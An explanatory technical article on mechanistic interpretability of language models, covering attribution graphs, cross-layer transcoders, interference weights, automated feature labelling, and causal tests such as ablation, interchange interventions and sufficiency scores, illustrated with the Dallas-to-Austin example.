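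For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses such a graph to test whether the model first identifies the state as Texas and then finds its capital, or has only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. Both would produce the same answer, so the researchers had to trace the features between the prompt and the answer.

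### Making influence linear

Features' contributions add up only if their influence is linear, so that doubling a feature's strength doubles its effect on every later feature. In a transformer, the MLPs, the attention weights and the rescaling of the residual stream all make this influence nonlinear.

Transcoders replace the MLPs. Ameisen and colleagues used a *cross-layer* transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. This shortens the graph. On a prompt about capital cities, ordinary transcoders produced a seven-step chain of "Copenhagen" features, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in the first layer.

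Transcoders alone are too inaccurate to stand in for a model's MLPs. Ameisen and colleagues tested an 18-layer research model on prompts that it predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. When their largest set of transcoder features replaced the MLPs, the model's most likely next token stayed the same only half the time. They therefore build a corrected version of the replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model and record its activations, then add each reconstruction error back as a fixed vector. They also hold the attention weights and the divisor in each rescaling step at their recorded values.

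The corrected version is guaranteed to reproduce every activation and output of the original on that prompt, because the error vectors make up for whatever the transcoders got wrong. The match is therefore not evidence that the transcoders compute things the way the MLPs do.

### The value of an edge

The nodes of the graph are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the reconstruction errors and the likeliest next tokens. A feature that is active on two tokens gets two nodes. The edge from a source s to a later feature t has the value

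A(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t)

where a(s) is the source's strength and w(s → t) is the strength of the connection. To get w, take the source's output vector, follow it along every route to the target through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads, take the dot product of what arrives with the target's input vector, and add up the routes.

Here is one edge with invented numbers. Suppose the residual stream has three dimensions and a "Texas" feature on the token "Dallas" has strength 4. Its only route to a "say Austin" feature on the last token, "is", runs through one attention head. The head's copying matrices turn the Texas feature's output vector into (1, 0, 2), the head gives "Dallas" an attention weight of 0.5, and rescaling divides by 2. For each unit of strength, (0.25, 0, 0.5) arrives. If the input vector of "say Austin" is (0.4, 1, 0.8), then

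w = 0.25 × 0.4 + 0 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5

A = 4 × 0.5 = 2

A feature's incoming edges add up, apart from a constant offset, to the number that determines whether it is active. Suppose "say Austin" also receives 1.5 from a "say a capital" feature, 0.4 from a "Dallas" feature, 0.6 from an error node and −0.3 from a feature for another city, bringing the total to 4.2. Each feature in this kind of transcoder has a threshold. It passes on any total above the threshold unchanged and replaces anything lower with zero. If the threshold for "say Austin" is 3, its strength is 4.2.

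The edge from Texas supplies only 2 of that 4.2, but removing Texas would reduce "say Austin" to zero, because the remaining 2.2 is below the threshold. The feature in effect requires both Texas and a request for a capital. The graph shows only a sum of contributions, so identifying the operation requires testing what happens when the inputs change.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, describe edge values as exact direct effects, conditional on the attention weights and rescaling. But features also affect the output indirectly, through other features. When Qwen-3 14B continues "Someone who handles financial records is", features for "accountant" help it choose "an" over "a". Changing the strength of such features had a much weaker effect when Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features, leaving only the direct edges. Much of the influence must have passed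 through intermediate features, such as those that promote "a" or "an".

### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which nodes to keep, Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the edges and divide each node's incoming values by their sum, so that they become shares. In the invented example the absolute values add up to 4.8, and the share from Texas is 2/4.8, or about 0.42. A path counts for the product of the shares along it. If "say Austin" provides half the input to the score for "Austin", the path from Texas through "say Austin" counts for about 0.21. A node's influence is the total for all its paths to the output. With the shares in a matrix M, these totals are the entries of

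M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

By default, the researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500. To measure what is lost, they calculate a completeness score, which is the share of the important nodes' input that comes from features still in the graph. On one prompt, cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowered the score from 0.87 to 0.70.

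Many of the remaining nodes have the same role. In a prompt about an invented organisation whose acronym ends in "DAG", three features responded to the word "Digital" in different spellings and contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym, and all three features fed the same later nodes. Researchers merge such nodes into a *supernode*. Ameisen and colleagues did this by hand because none of the automatic methods they tried could produce all the groupings they needed.

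Grouping is necessary partly because dictionaries split a concept into many narrow features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The right groups also depend on the prompt. A "Digital" feature belongs with features for other words starting with D when the prompt calls for an acronym, but not when it asks about electronics. Supernodes therefore depend partly on the researcher's judgement, and so does any formula that uses them as variables.

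### The Dallas graph

After grouping, the graph for the Dallas prompt had one route from "Dallas" to "Texas" and another from "capital" to "say a capital", both leading to "say Austin". It also had a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that skipped "Texas". Lindsey and colleagues concluded that the model uses two-step reasoning and the shortcut in parallel.

They tested this in the original model by setting groups of features to negative multiples of their normal strengths. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" nearly unchanged. Suppressing "say a capital" stopped the model from answering with capitals.

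In the most convincing test, Lindsey and colleagues swapped one state's features for another's. They built a second graph for the same question about Oakland and found its "California" features. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model output "Sacramento". Swapping in places that are not US states sometimes required much stronger activation.

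The agreement is more impressive because the researchers fixed their labels and groups before they measured any effects. Some of the agreement was automatic, however, since their technique holds the layers up to a chosen point at the altered values, and direct effects before that point therefore have to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to the model's final output because the technique does not fix it in this way.

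The Dallas prompt is also a success chosen from the many prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried. They estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of them.

### What the graph leaves out

Because the attention weights are frozen, the graph shows what information an attention head copied from a token, but not why the head attended to that token. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to it. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but omits the step that identified 1945 as correct.

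Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, partly filled this gap. A head's score for a token is a dot product between a query and a key, and each of these comes from a sum of features. Multiplying out the two sums gives one term for every pair of features:

score ≈ sum over all pairs of fᵢ × gⱼ × (dᵢ · W dⱼ)

Here fᵢ is the strength of a feature with direction dᵢ on the current token, gⱼ is the strength of a feature with direction dⱼ on the earlier token, and W combines the head's query and key matrices. Offsets and reconstruction errors add further terms.

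In the "Aunt Sally" text, one of the important pairs involved features for the names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues stopped the relevant heads from matching these features on the "Sally" token, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. They had to intervene on about 3–10% of the model's heads, apparently because other heads compensated. In the multiple-choice question, the heads responded to features that mark an answer as correct.

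This method has its own drawbacks. To assign each edge to particular heads, Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoders with SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, so influence through the MLPs was no longer linear. A head's attention weights also depend on the scores of all the competing tokens, and researchers still have to search by hand for why the other tokens received little weight. OpenMOSS, another interpretability group, added interpretable attention units to the graph. Neuronpedia, a website for inspecting features, can generate such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. Better tools for attention are important for finding simple operations because attention heads perform the main comparison in the line-breaking example.

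A trace also stops when it reaches an *error node*, because error nodes influence later nodes but have no incoming edges. The largest dictionary that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Haiku had 30 million features and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. The problem is worse on unusual text. Haiku refused a scrambled-letter request for malware, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and they could not trace the source of the refusal.

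The graph also omits inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the output. For example, Haiku has "can't answer" features that stay inactive when it recognises a name. To find them, the researchers compared a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin", and focused on features active in at least one of the prompts.

Even the features in the graph may interact differently in the original model. On the Copenhagen prompt, the researchers also saw "Copenhagen" features activate a "Denmark" feature, after which features for the two reinforced each other in a chain. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this chain, although the original model may work that way. Ameisen and colleagues made the same small changes in the original model and in the corrected version behind the graph. The effects were similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about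 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers, so short stretches of a graph are more trustworthy than long ones.

Finally, each graph covers one prompt. The attention weights, errors and active features can all change when the prompt names a different city. Lindsey and colleagues had to build a graph for the Oakland prompt to learn that it followed the same pattern.

### Reading connections from the weights

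A researcher could avoid this limitation by reading the connections directly from the model's parameters. A *virtual weight* is the dot product of one transcoder feature's output vector with another's input vector, and it is the same on every prompt. In principle, the list of virtual weights from a "Texas" feature would show what that feature does in general.

In practice, the list contains many *interference weights*, which are connections that do nothing useful or even make predictions worse. They arise because many feature directions overlap in the residual stream, so two features that are never active together can still have a large virtual weight between them. Ameisen and colleagues looked at a feature that promotes the names of games, and many of its largest virtual weights led to features with no clear relation to games.

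They improved the list by multiplying each virtual weight by a measure of how strongly the two features are active together:

adjusted weight = virtual weight × (average of a(s) × a(t)) / (average of a(t))

After this adjustment, more of the top connections made sense, but some connections with tiny virtual weights also ranked highly, so the ranking partly reflected which features tend to be active together. The adjustment also hides inhibition, because a feature that reliably switches another off is never active alongside it.

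In August, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied the problem in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, using a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, small enough to examine thoroughly. They fitted a transcoder to its MLP and wrote out every connection between tokens, positions, features and outputs, which gave about 331 million virtual weights.

The main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE. After the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". But the largest virtual weight directly from "IN" to an output token is for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight connects the two tokens without passing through any learned feature, so a poor dictionary cannot have caused it.

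Turner and colleagues measured each connection's *effectiveness*, an estimate of how much removing it would change the model's output probabilities, and its *helpfulness*, how much removing it would increase the model's loss. The "utions" connection was harmful, but about a thousand times less effective than the most effective connections from "IN", because other contributions outweighed it. When they ranked the connections from "IN" by effectiveness, "utions" was no longer among the top connections and "E" rose to second place.

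The size of a virtual weight was generally an unreliable guide. The largest weights were useful for a feature that responds to Chinese text, but for one that responds to French word endings, they involved Arabic script. Effectiveness was a better guide. Removing the least effective 70% of all connections increased the loss by only about 0.01 nats (the unit of loss), compared with a total of about 3.3, and removing 85% increased it by less than 0.1. The great majority of the most effective connections were helpful.

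The part that remained was still far too large to read. In a random sample of 7,765 connections, 47.6% were helpful on average. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would take 2.43% of the connections, or about 8 million, which is nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. They suspect that the problem is the choice of units, and that the same model might look sparse if described in terms of, for example, languages or parts of speech. If they are right, researchers will still need to look for better units even after removing interference.

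Researchers can also train transcoders to have few connections between features from the start. In *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders*, two features are either connected or not, so researchers don't have to choose a cut-off for weak connections. But training for sparsity may produce a tidy circuit that the model does not use. Turner and colleagues cite a replication of related work on transformers with mostly zero weights, which found that the small circuits could be unfaithful to the model.

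Weights are easier to read where a feature connects directly to words. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) compared each SAE feature's output direction with the directions the model uses to score next tokens. In two Gemma 2 models, about a quarter of features pointed to a coherent set of words. In Llama-3.1-8B, the proportion was near zero in the early layers and over 50% in the last one. They checked these readings by ablation. In 88–100% of pairs, depending on the test, removing a feature with a coherent set of words changed the score of its predicted word more than removing a comparable feature without one. This method can identify "say Austin" more easily than the steps that lead to it.

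### Automating labels and groups

Annotating a graph by hand takes one or two hours, which limits how many prompts researchers can study. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* was an early attempt to automate this work. It tested features on extra prompts and grouped the features by how they responded. Its author had medium confidence in the method for short factual prompts on a small model and low confidence for larger models or long reasoning.

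In *ADAG* (April 2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues automated the whole process for the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using the tracing method from their January paper on neuron circuits. For each neuron, their system calculates how much each word of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each likely next token. It then groups neurons that are similar in both respects, and a language model describes the groups.

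On the Dallas question, the system found a group it labelled "Dallas Texas". Ablating this group lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Ablating a group that promotes the first token of capital cities made the model answer "Texas". These results fit the two-step account, though the researchers chose the number of groups themselves.

The researchers also scored descriptions by how well another model could use them to predict the neurons' contributions. Machine-written descriptions did about as well as an expert's for the inputs (0.774 against 0.779) and better for the outputs (0.812 against 0.648). The comparison gave the machine an advantage, because the researchers kept the best of 20 machine-written descriptions for each group.

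In August, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) introduced a simpler method in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. They used GPT-5 mini to describe each feature from five passages that activate it and the tokens it promotes, then to sort the descriptions into groups and revise the result. They tested the method on transcoder graphs of Gemma-2-2B for 100 two-step questions about capitals. The intermediate step was a US state in half of the questions and a country in the other half.

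The pipeline produced a group for the intermediate step in 97 of the 100 prompts. In two of the other three, the feature was present but the pipeline had not grouped it, and in the third, the pruned graph contained no such feature. Suppressing the groups lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling their strength raised it, even on questions Gemma had got wrong.

The score of 97 is impressive, but having the question as well as the descriptions made GPT-5 mini's task easier. Its training data presumably included the fact that Dallas is in Texas, so it could anticipate which step to look for. It was instructed to name groups from the descriptions alone, and the suppression test confirms that the groups matter, but neither fact shows how often it would find a step that nobody expected.

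Patel and colleagues began to address that question by annotating 1,000 graphs for sentences from Wikipedia. Another language model rated the graphs, and the researchers used the ratings to choose ten for review. They found two of them interesting. In one, the text described a highway that follows "the North", and Gemma continued it with "Fork". River features were active although the text had not mentioned water, and when the researchers let the model keep writing, it produced "Fork of the Flathead River".

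Cost is no longer a serious obstacle, at about five cents for a small graph and 60 cents for one with 585 features. Label quality is a bigger problem. The pipeline ignores where each feature is active and how the features connect, and Patel and colleagues found its labels too coarse to capture the known structure on arithmetic questions. It also limits a group's name to five words, which is enough to name a concept like "Texas" but not to give a formula. To write a formula, a researcher has to measure how a feature's strength changes as a number increases.

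## Turning the features into a formula and testing it

An attribution graph shows which features mattered on one prompt, but a formula must hold for every value of the quantities in it. To get from the graph to a formula, researchers vary one suspected quantity across many texts and measure how the model's activations change.

Gurnee and colleagues needed this step even to understand their features. They had found dozens that seemed vaguely related to newlines, but they could not tell how these differed by reading the passages that activated each one. The differences became clear when they measured the features on text they had generated for the purpose. They also learned from the features what to measure. Their earlier attempt with probes had failed partly because they did not know to separate the width of a line from the number of characters already on it, and did not expect the model to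 store the width only on newline tokens.

### From a graph to a formula

The researcher first builds a synthetic dataset in which the suspected quantity, n, takes each of its values many times while everything else varies as freely as possible. To study line breaking, Gurnee and colleagues took ordinary prose, removed the newlines, and rewrapped it at widths of 15, 20 and so on up to 150 characters. A script could then count the characters at every token.

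Next, the researcher plots each feature's average strength at each value of n. Most features show no clear relationship with n. The researcher keeps those whose averages change smoothly and by a large amount as n varies. These form a *feature family*, in which each member typically responds to its own range of n, and neighbouring ranges overlap.

The researcher then averages the model's own activations separately for each value of n, giving one vector μₙ per value. Averaging cancels whatever varies independently of n. The principal components of these vectors are the directions in which they differ most, and a few may account for nearly all the variation. Those few span the subspace in which the model appears to store n, and the averages trace a curve through it, called a *feature manifold*. Rebuilding the activations from the feature family alone should give roughly the same curve, and if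 it doesn't, the family is missing part of how the model represents n.

The last step is to find out what the model's weights do to this curve. Suppose the graph points to an attention head that compares n on the current token with a second quantity, m, on an earlier token. The researcher multiplies the averages for n by the head's query matrix and those for m by its key matrix, then takes the dot product of every pair:

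score(n, m) = (W_Q μₙ) · (W_K νₘ)

Here νₘ is the average activation for each value of m. The pattern in this table suggests the operation. If the largest scores lie along a diagonal, where m exceeds n by a fixed amount, the head has in effect rotated one curve onto the other with an offset, and its score depends on the difference between m and n. If the rows differ only in scale, the score is the product of a number that depends on n and one that depends on m. A random head in the same layer serves as a control, since its table should show no such alignment.

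Nothing so far shows that the model uses the curve. Any set of averages has principal components, and these averages also reflect whatever tends to change along with n. In wrapped text, for example, the number of tokens since the last newline rises with the number of characters. The table also describes averages, while the model operates on single tokens.

### A feature's response and its effect

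The procedure selects features by how they respond to n, but a formula has to describe how they affect the model's output. Guo, Li and Chen examined this gap in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (October 2026). One of their examples is a model with two internal numbers that are equal on every input, where only the second affects the output. The first number predicts the output perfectly, even though changing it has no effect on the output.

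They tested how often this matters in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, with one SAE for each and eleven tasks, including capitals, antonyms and simple addition. They selected features on 7,063 prompts and measured effects on another 1,755. For each selected feature they compared two predictions of what an intervention would do. One was the slope of a regression of the model's output on the feature's strength. The other used the gradient, which describes how the output responds to a very small change in each number of the activation:

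predicted effect = change to the activation · gradient of the output

Computing the gradient requires one backward pass per prompt. The effect it predicted for changing a feature was typically only 3–5% as large as the regression slope. When the researchers made small changes to features in the model, the results matched the gradient almost exactly. When they ablated single features, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of change in 91–97% of cases where the ablation had any effect, compared with 17–35% for the regression.

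The regression appears to do worse than guessing, partly because it used only the last token. It predicted no effect for features that were inactive there, and the researchers counted those predictions as wrong. The regression was also poor at identifying the feature with the largest effect. It succeeded in one of 28 comparisons, while the gradient succeeded in 16 and the feature-importance score used to select the candidates succeeded in three. The gradient is also limited because it describes small changes. When the researchers pushed features to five times their largest observed strength, the real effect differed from the prediction by more than half in most cases.

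Two other studies from autumn 2026 support this. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, intervening on features selected for predicting a model's mistakes corrected 0.189% of wrong answers, compared with 0.058% for random active features, a real but very small difference. After adjustment for the size of the intervention, the selected features kept their advantage on the model's margin between answers in only one of two conditions. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* compared features chosen at a concept's own token with features chosen just before it. Features chosen at the earlier position were worse for detection in all ten models but better for controlling the output in some of them.

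A feature family chosen from response curves is therefore a list of candidates. Starting from an attribution graph gives some protection, because each edge weight is a feature's strength multiplied by the sensitivity of something later in the model to that feature. But the graph holds parts of the model fixed, so only an intervention on the original model can show that a proposed subspace matters in it.

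### Ablating the subspace

The simplest such intervention removes the subspace and leaves the rest of the activation alone:

x′ = x − Px

The matrix P keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the subspace. Removing that part should make the model worse at the behaviour and leave it about as good at everything else, while removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions should have little effect. Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern for the character count, and *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) used the same test and control in November.

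Removing a random subspace is a weak control. An activation has thousands of dimensions, so six random directions hold very little of its variation, whereas the leading principal components hold a lot by construction. Removing that much variation might do damage regardless of what information it carried, so a fairer control would remove a similar amount.

In July 2026, Cho, Wu and colleagues used controls of this kind in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* They studied features that stand for a single word, so ablating one should lower the model's score for that word. They paired each feature with a random one from the same dictionary whose average strength was within a factor of two of its own. Across seven combinations of model and dictionary, ablating the word's feature lowered the word's score significantly more than ablating the control did in 178 of 208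 layers.

The result depended on the dictionary. On Gemma-3-1B, the effect was significant in 9 of 26 layers with Gemma Scope and in 18 of 25 with a dictionary trained by BatchTopK, a variant of top-k. With Llama Scope, other features seemed to compensate immediately. The word's rank in the same layer at most doubled in 96–98% of cases, compared with 62–71% for Gemma Scope on the Gemma 2 models. Both the model and the dictionary differ in that comparison, so either could explain the difference, but the Gemma-3-1B comparison uses the same model throughout. A weak effect from ablating one feature may therefore mean only that the dictionary divides the job among several features. Ablating a whole subspace partly avoids this problem because it removes the directions however many features share them.

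The result also depends on the value that replaces the subspace. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary choice, since there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for the model. *Mean ablation* uses the average over a set of inputs, *resample ablation* uses the value from another input, and *optimal ablation* uses the constant that least harms the model's predictions. An effect that appears under only one of these methods may come from the replacement value.

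Even a well-controlled ablation shows only that the model depends on something in the subspace, which may also hold unrelated features. Gurnee and colleagues considered this unlikely for the character count, because the count is present on nearly every token and other features would find it harder to share its subspace. Ablation also can't distinguish between formulas, as in the toy example of the French quotation.

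### Substituting another value

A stronger test makes the model act as though n had a different value. The researcher subtracts the average activation for the true value and adds the average for another:

x′ = x − μ_old + μ_new

To change only the subspace, they add P(μ_new − μ_old) instead. Suppose the average activations are (2, 1, 0) for n = 42 and (1, 2, 0) for n = 30, and the activation on one token is (2.3, 0.9, 4). Substituting 30 for 42 gives (1.3, 1.9, 4). The activation still has the same differences from the average, including the 4 in the last position, which is unrelated to n.

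The researcher can repeat this for every value of n and compare the results with the formula. If the formula implies that the output changes when n passes 40, the model's output should change close to 40. A match at many values is much better evidence for the formula than a drop in performance, because a rival formula would usually imply a change at a different value.

A model may store the same quantity in several places. If a researcher changes one copy but misses another, the model is left with contradictory information, and a correct formula can appear to fail. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the character counts on the last two tokens in three adjacent layers, and set the earlier token's count six characters lower so that the two were consistent.

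The test can also succeed for the wrong reason. The averages also include anything that rises and falls with n in the dataset, so the model may be responding to that instead of n. Building a dataset in which the two vary separately fixes this.

When researchers edit features instead of averages, they may replace an activation with one rebuilt from the edited features. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) explains that this also removes the reconstruction error, so the measured effect reflects both the edit and the missing error. Adding the error back isolates the effect of the edit, but the resulting activation may still be one that no real text would produce.

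### Swapping a subspace between prompts

Averages smooth over the details of individual tokens. A swap takes the value from a real activation instead. The *base* is the prompt whose run the researcher alters, and the *source* supplies the new value:

x′ = x_base − P x_base + P x_source

The researcher makes the same swap in the formula and checks whether its output matches the model's. Suppose a model judges whether one number, a, is greater than another, b. The base has a = 7 and b = 4, so the answer is yes. The source has a = 2 and b = 9. Replacing only the base's subspace for a with the source's should make the model compare 2 with 4 and answer no. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps on which the model's output matches the formula's.

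The accuracy has to be compared with a baseline. If only 30 of 100 swaps should change the answer, a subspace that has no effect on the answer still scores 70%, because the answer should stay the same in the other 70 cases. A researcher can avoid this by reporting accuracy separately for the swaps that should change the answer, or by testing only those swaps.

The swap also requires a subspace, and principal components are only one way to get it. *Distributed alignment search* looks for the subspace that makes the swap work. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced the method. It learns a matrix R that rotates the activation, swaps the first k coordinates of the rotated vector, and rotates the result back:

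x′ = R⁻¹(first k coordinates of R x_source, remaining coordinates of R x_base)

Training adjusts R to raise interchange accuracy and leaves the model unchanged. On the two tasks in the 2023 paper, the learned subspaces did at least as well as the best groups of whole neurons found by exhaustive search, and one reached 100% interchange accuracy. Researchers originally had to try different values of k by hand. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) added a mask so that training sets k as well as the rotation, and *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) used a version of this method to investigate how models keep track of people's pronouns.

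*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a paper on whether a model has only one correct mechanistic explanation, describes this strategy as "what-then-where", in which the researcher chooses an algorithm and then searches for a place in the model that fits it. A high score shows that the search found such a place, but a search for a different algorithm might also have succeeded. The researcher should therefore run the same search for the rival formulas and measure accuracy on swaps not used in training.

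### When a search finds the wrong subspace

A subspace found by search can work even on new swaps without being what the model uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) demonstrates this with a network that has three hidden units. An input of x sets the units to (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The network returns x using only the third unit, because the first doesn't affect the output and the second is zero on every input.

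Now take a base of x = 1 and a source of x = 5, and swap the direction halfway between the first two units. The formula for the swap gives

(1, 0, 1) − (0.5, 0.5, 0) + (2.5, 2.5, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which matches the source's answer even though the swap did not touch the unit that the network uses. The swapped direction mixes the first unit, which differs between the two inputs but has no effect on the output, with the second, which affects the output but never varies on real inputs. The swap therefore carries the difference in the first unit into the second and activates a pathway that is inactive on every real input. A search that rewards only the right output does not rule out such directions.

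To detect it, the paper recommends removing the part of the direction that later layers cannot read and repeating the swap with what remains. In the example, only the second unit remains, so the swap replaces zero with zero and changes nothing. Researchers can also check how much real inputs vary along the remaining part.

Another control is to swap the whole component that contains the subspace. In the example, swapping both of the first two units gives (5, 0, 1) and an output of 1, so the whole swap has no effect even though swapping along one direction inside it has the full effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) finds the same pattern in results on sentences like the one about Alice, Bob and the snack. Swapping a misleading direction in one MLP reduced GPT-2's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, but swapping that MLP's whole output moved it slightly the other way (−8%). However, a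 direction that the original researchers had validated also had a larger effect than the whole swap at its site. A larger effect from the direction is therefore a reason to investigate further, but doesn't prove that the direction is wrong. Checking that the altered activation has a normal size does not help much, because a swap along one direction is never larger than the full difference between the two prompts.

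*Whose Effect Is It?* also cites a reply to the objection, in which Wu and colleagues (2024) argued that such effects can still be meaningful. That is reasonable if the aim is to control a model, since the swap does change its output. But a reduction is meant to describe what the model does on ordinary text, so a pathway that ordinary text never activates cannot be part of the explanation.

The procedure described at the start of this section is less exposed to the problem because it finds its subspace from how activations vary with n, without optimising for an effect on the output. If a search finds nearly the same subspace, both results are more credible.

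### Keeping only the proposed parts

The tests so far change the proposed parts and leave the rest of the model running. The reverse test asks whether those parts are enough. The researcher ablates every component under study except the ones in the explanation, and calculates

normalised sufficiency = (score with only the proposed parts − score with none) / (score of the full model − score with none)

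Suppose the score is the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. It is 4.0 in the full model, 0.5 with all the components replaced by their averages, and 3.3 with only the proposed parts left running. The result is

(3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8

The proposed parts recover 80% of what the ablation removed. The calculation subtracts the score with none of these parts because the rest of the model can also produce some of the behaviour. If that score had been 3.0, most of the behaviour would have come from outside the tested parts, and the same 3.3 would give a recovery of only 0.3 / 1.0 = 0.3. Without the subtraction, dividing 3.3 by 4.0 would give 0.825 in both cases.

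In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) used the simpler ratio for sufficiency and also tested necessity. They deleted what a dictionary had reconstructed, kept the reconstruction error, and compared the damage with the damage from mean ablation. If deleting the reconstruction does much less damage, the error contains information that the explanation lacks. They also built a dictionary from labels, such as which name appears twice in a sentence, to see what score good features could reach. The SAEs were worse than this dictionary at controlling the model. In some cases an SAE learned only the larger of two relevant variables, even when they differed only slightly in size.

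An average score of 0.8 can come from one prompt at 1.4 and another at 0.2, so researchers should report the spread as well. Scores above 1 are possible because the ablation may remove components that pushed the model away from the right answer. Keeping too many parts of the model can also inflate the score, because a large enough portion will perform well whatever the explanation.

A high sufficiency score is evidence that the researcher has found the right parts, but it doesn't show what operation they perform. To test a formula for the operation, the researcher can replace the parts' activity on each prompt with the values the formula gives, then recalculate the sufficiency score. Repeating the test with a deliberately wrong formula shows how much of the score depends on the formula being right.

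### A replacement that works another way

A learned replacement for part of a model can pass a sufficiency test while computing the answer differently from the original. Olah (2025) gives a small example in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*. A layer computes the absolute value of each input number as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and a transcoder trained on it normally recovers these two parts. Olah then made 5% of the training data copies of one point, with ones in the first three positions and zeros elsewhere. The transcoder learned an extra feature that was active on that point and output the whole answer for it. The original layer treats the point like any other, but the transcoder memorised it because the training objective rewards sparsity, and using one feature is sparser than using three.

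Olah notes that such divergence is limited, because a transcoder must match the model's activations after every layer. Similarly, two sorting programs whose memory must agree after each step are probably the same program. Cross-layer transcoders loosen this constraint because their features can write directly to later layers.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, listed by the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tested a consequence of this. The researchers built a two-layer network by hand that checks whether a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer makes the two comparisons and the second combines them. According to a longer write-up of the study, the cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs but used no features in the second layer. Instead, eight features in the first layer acted as a lookup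 table and wrote the final answer directly. Anyone tracing the cross-layer transcoder would conclude that the network has one step, although an ordinary transcoder found both steps.

The shortcut arises from the sparsity penalty, which depends on the length of all of a feature's output vectors joined together. The penalty for one feature that writes to N layers is about √N times the penalty for a feature that writes to one layer, while the penalty for N separate features is N times as large. The researchers found signs of the same bias in real models. In GPT-2, the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while ordinary transcoders had similar numbers across layers.

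The researchers also compared ordinary transcoders with a cross-layer transcoder on Gemma-2-2B's completion of the MIT software licence, where the next word is "sell". The ordinary transcoders included features for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing these features changed the prediction to "selling", and in an invented licence it pushed the predictions towards words such as "publishing" and "printing". The cross-layer transcoder had no such features, and its graph suggested pure memorisation. Nobody knows the true mechanism, so the ordinary transcoders could be the misleading ones, but the effects of suppressing their features make that less likely.

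Shabalin and Piotrowski similarly distinguish reconstruction, which measures how closely each replaced layer matches the original, from replacement, which measures how well the whole model works with the new layers. They show that the two can diverge. They also ask that a change to the replacement model have the same effect as the same change to the original model.

Training can also help. Olah added a penalty for differences between the transcoder's Jacobian, a table of how sensitive each output is to each input, and the layer's. This removed the memorising feature, although some of the others became slightly mixed. Olah does not think transcoders for real models should match the Jacobian perfectly, since part of it probably reflects superposition.

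The best protection against a mistaken reduction is that every test in this section can run on the original model. A transcoder may suggest the wrong variables, but it cannot make a swap succeed once it has been removed from the model. The remaining danger is that the graph skips an intermediate variable, because a formula that links the inputs to the output may still pass every test of those inputs. To check for a skipped variable, the write-up recommends blocking the information that passes from one layer to the next. If the behaviour survives, the layers were probably reinforcing a single feature, and if it fails, the later layer was using something that the earlier one had computed.

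### Predicting a failure

A reader of the write-up argued that getting the mechanism wrong matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs, and suggested trying the toy network on inputs other than the 16 it was built for. Two mechanisms can produce the same outputs on all familiar text but different outputs on other inputs, so the most demanding test of an explanation is to use it to find an input on which the model should fail, before anyone has seen that failure.

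In this test, unlike the others, the researcher changes only the text, so no artificial edit to the model's activations can trigger a dormant pathway. The test is also stricter, because a model that performs a behaviour well should succeed on most inputs, and a vague or mistaken explanation is unlikely to identify the exceptions.

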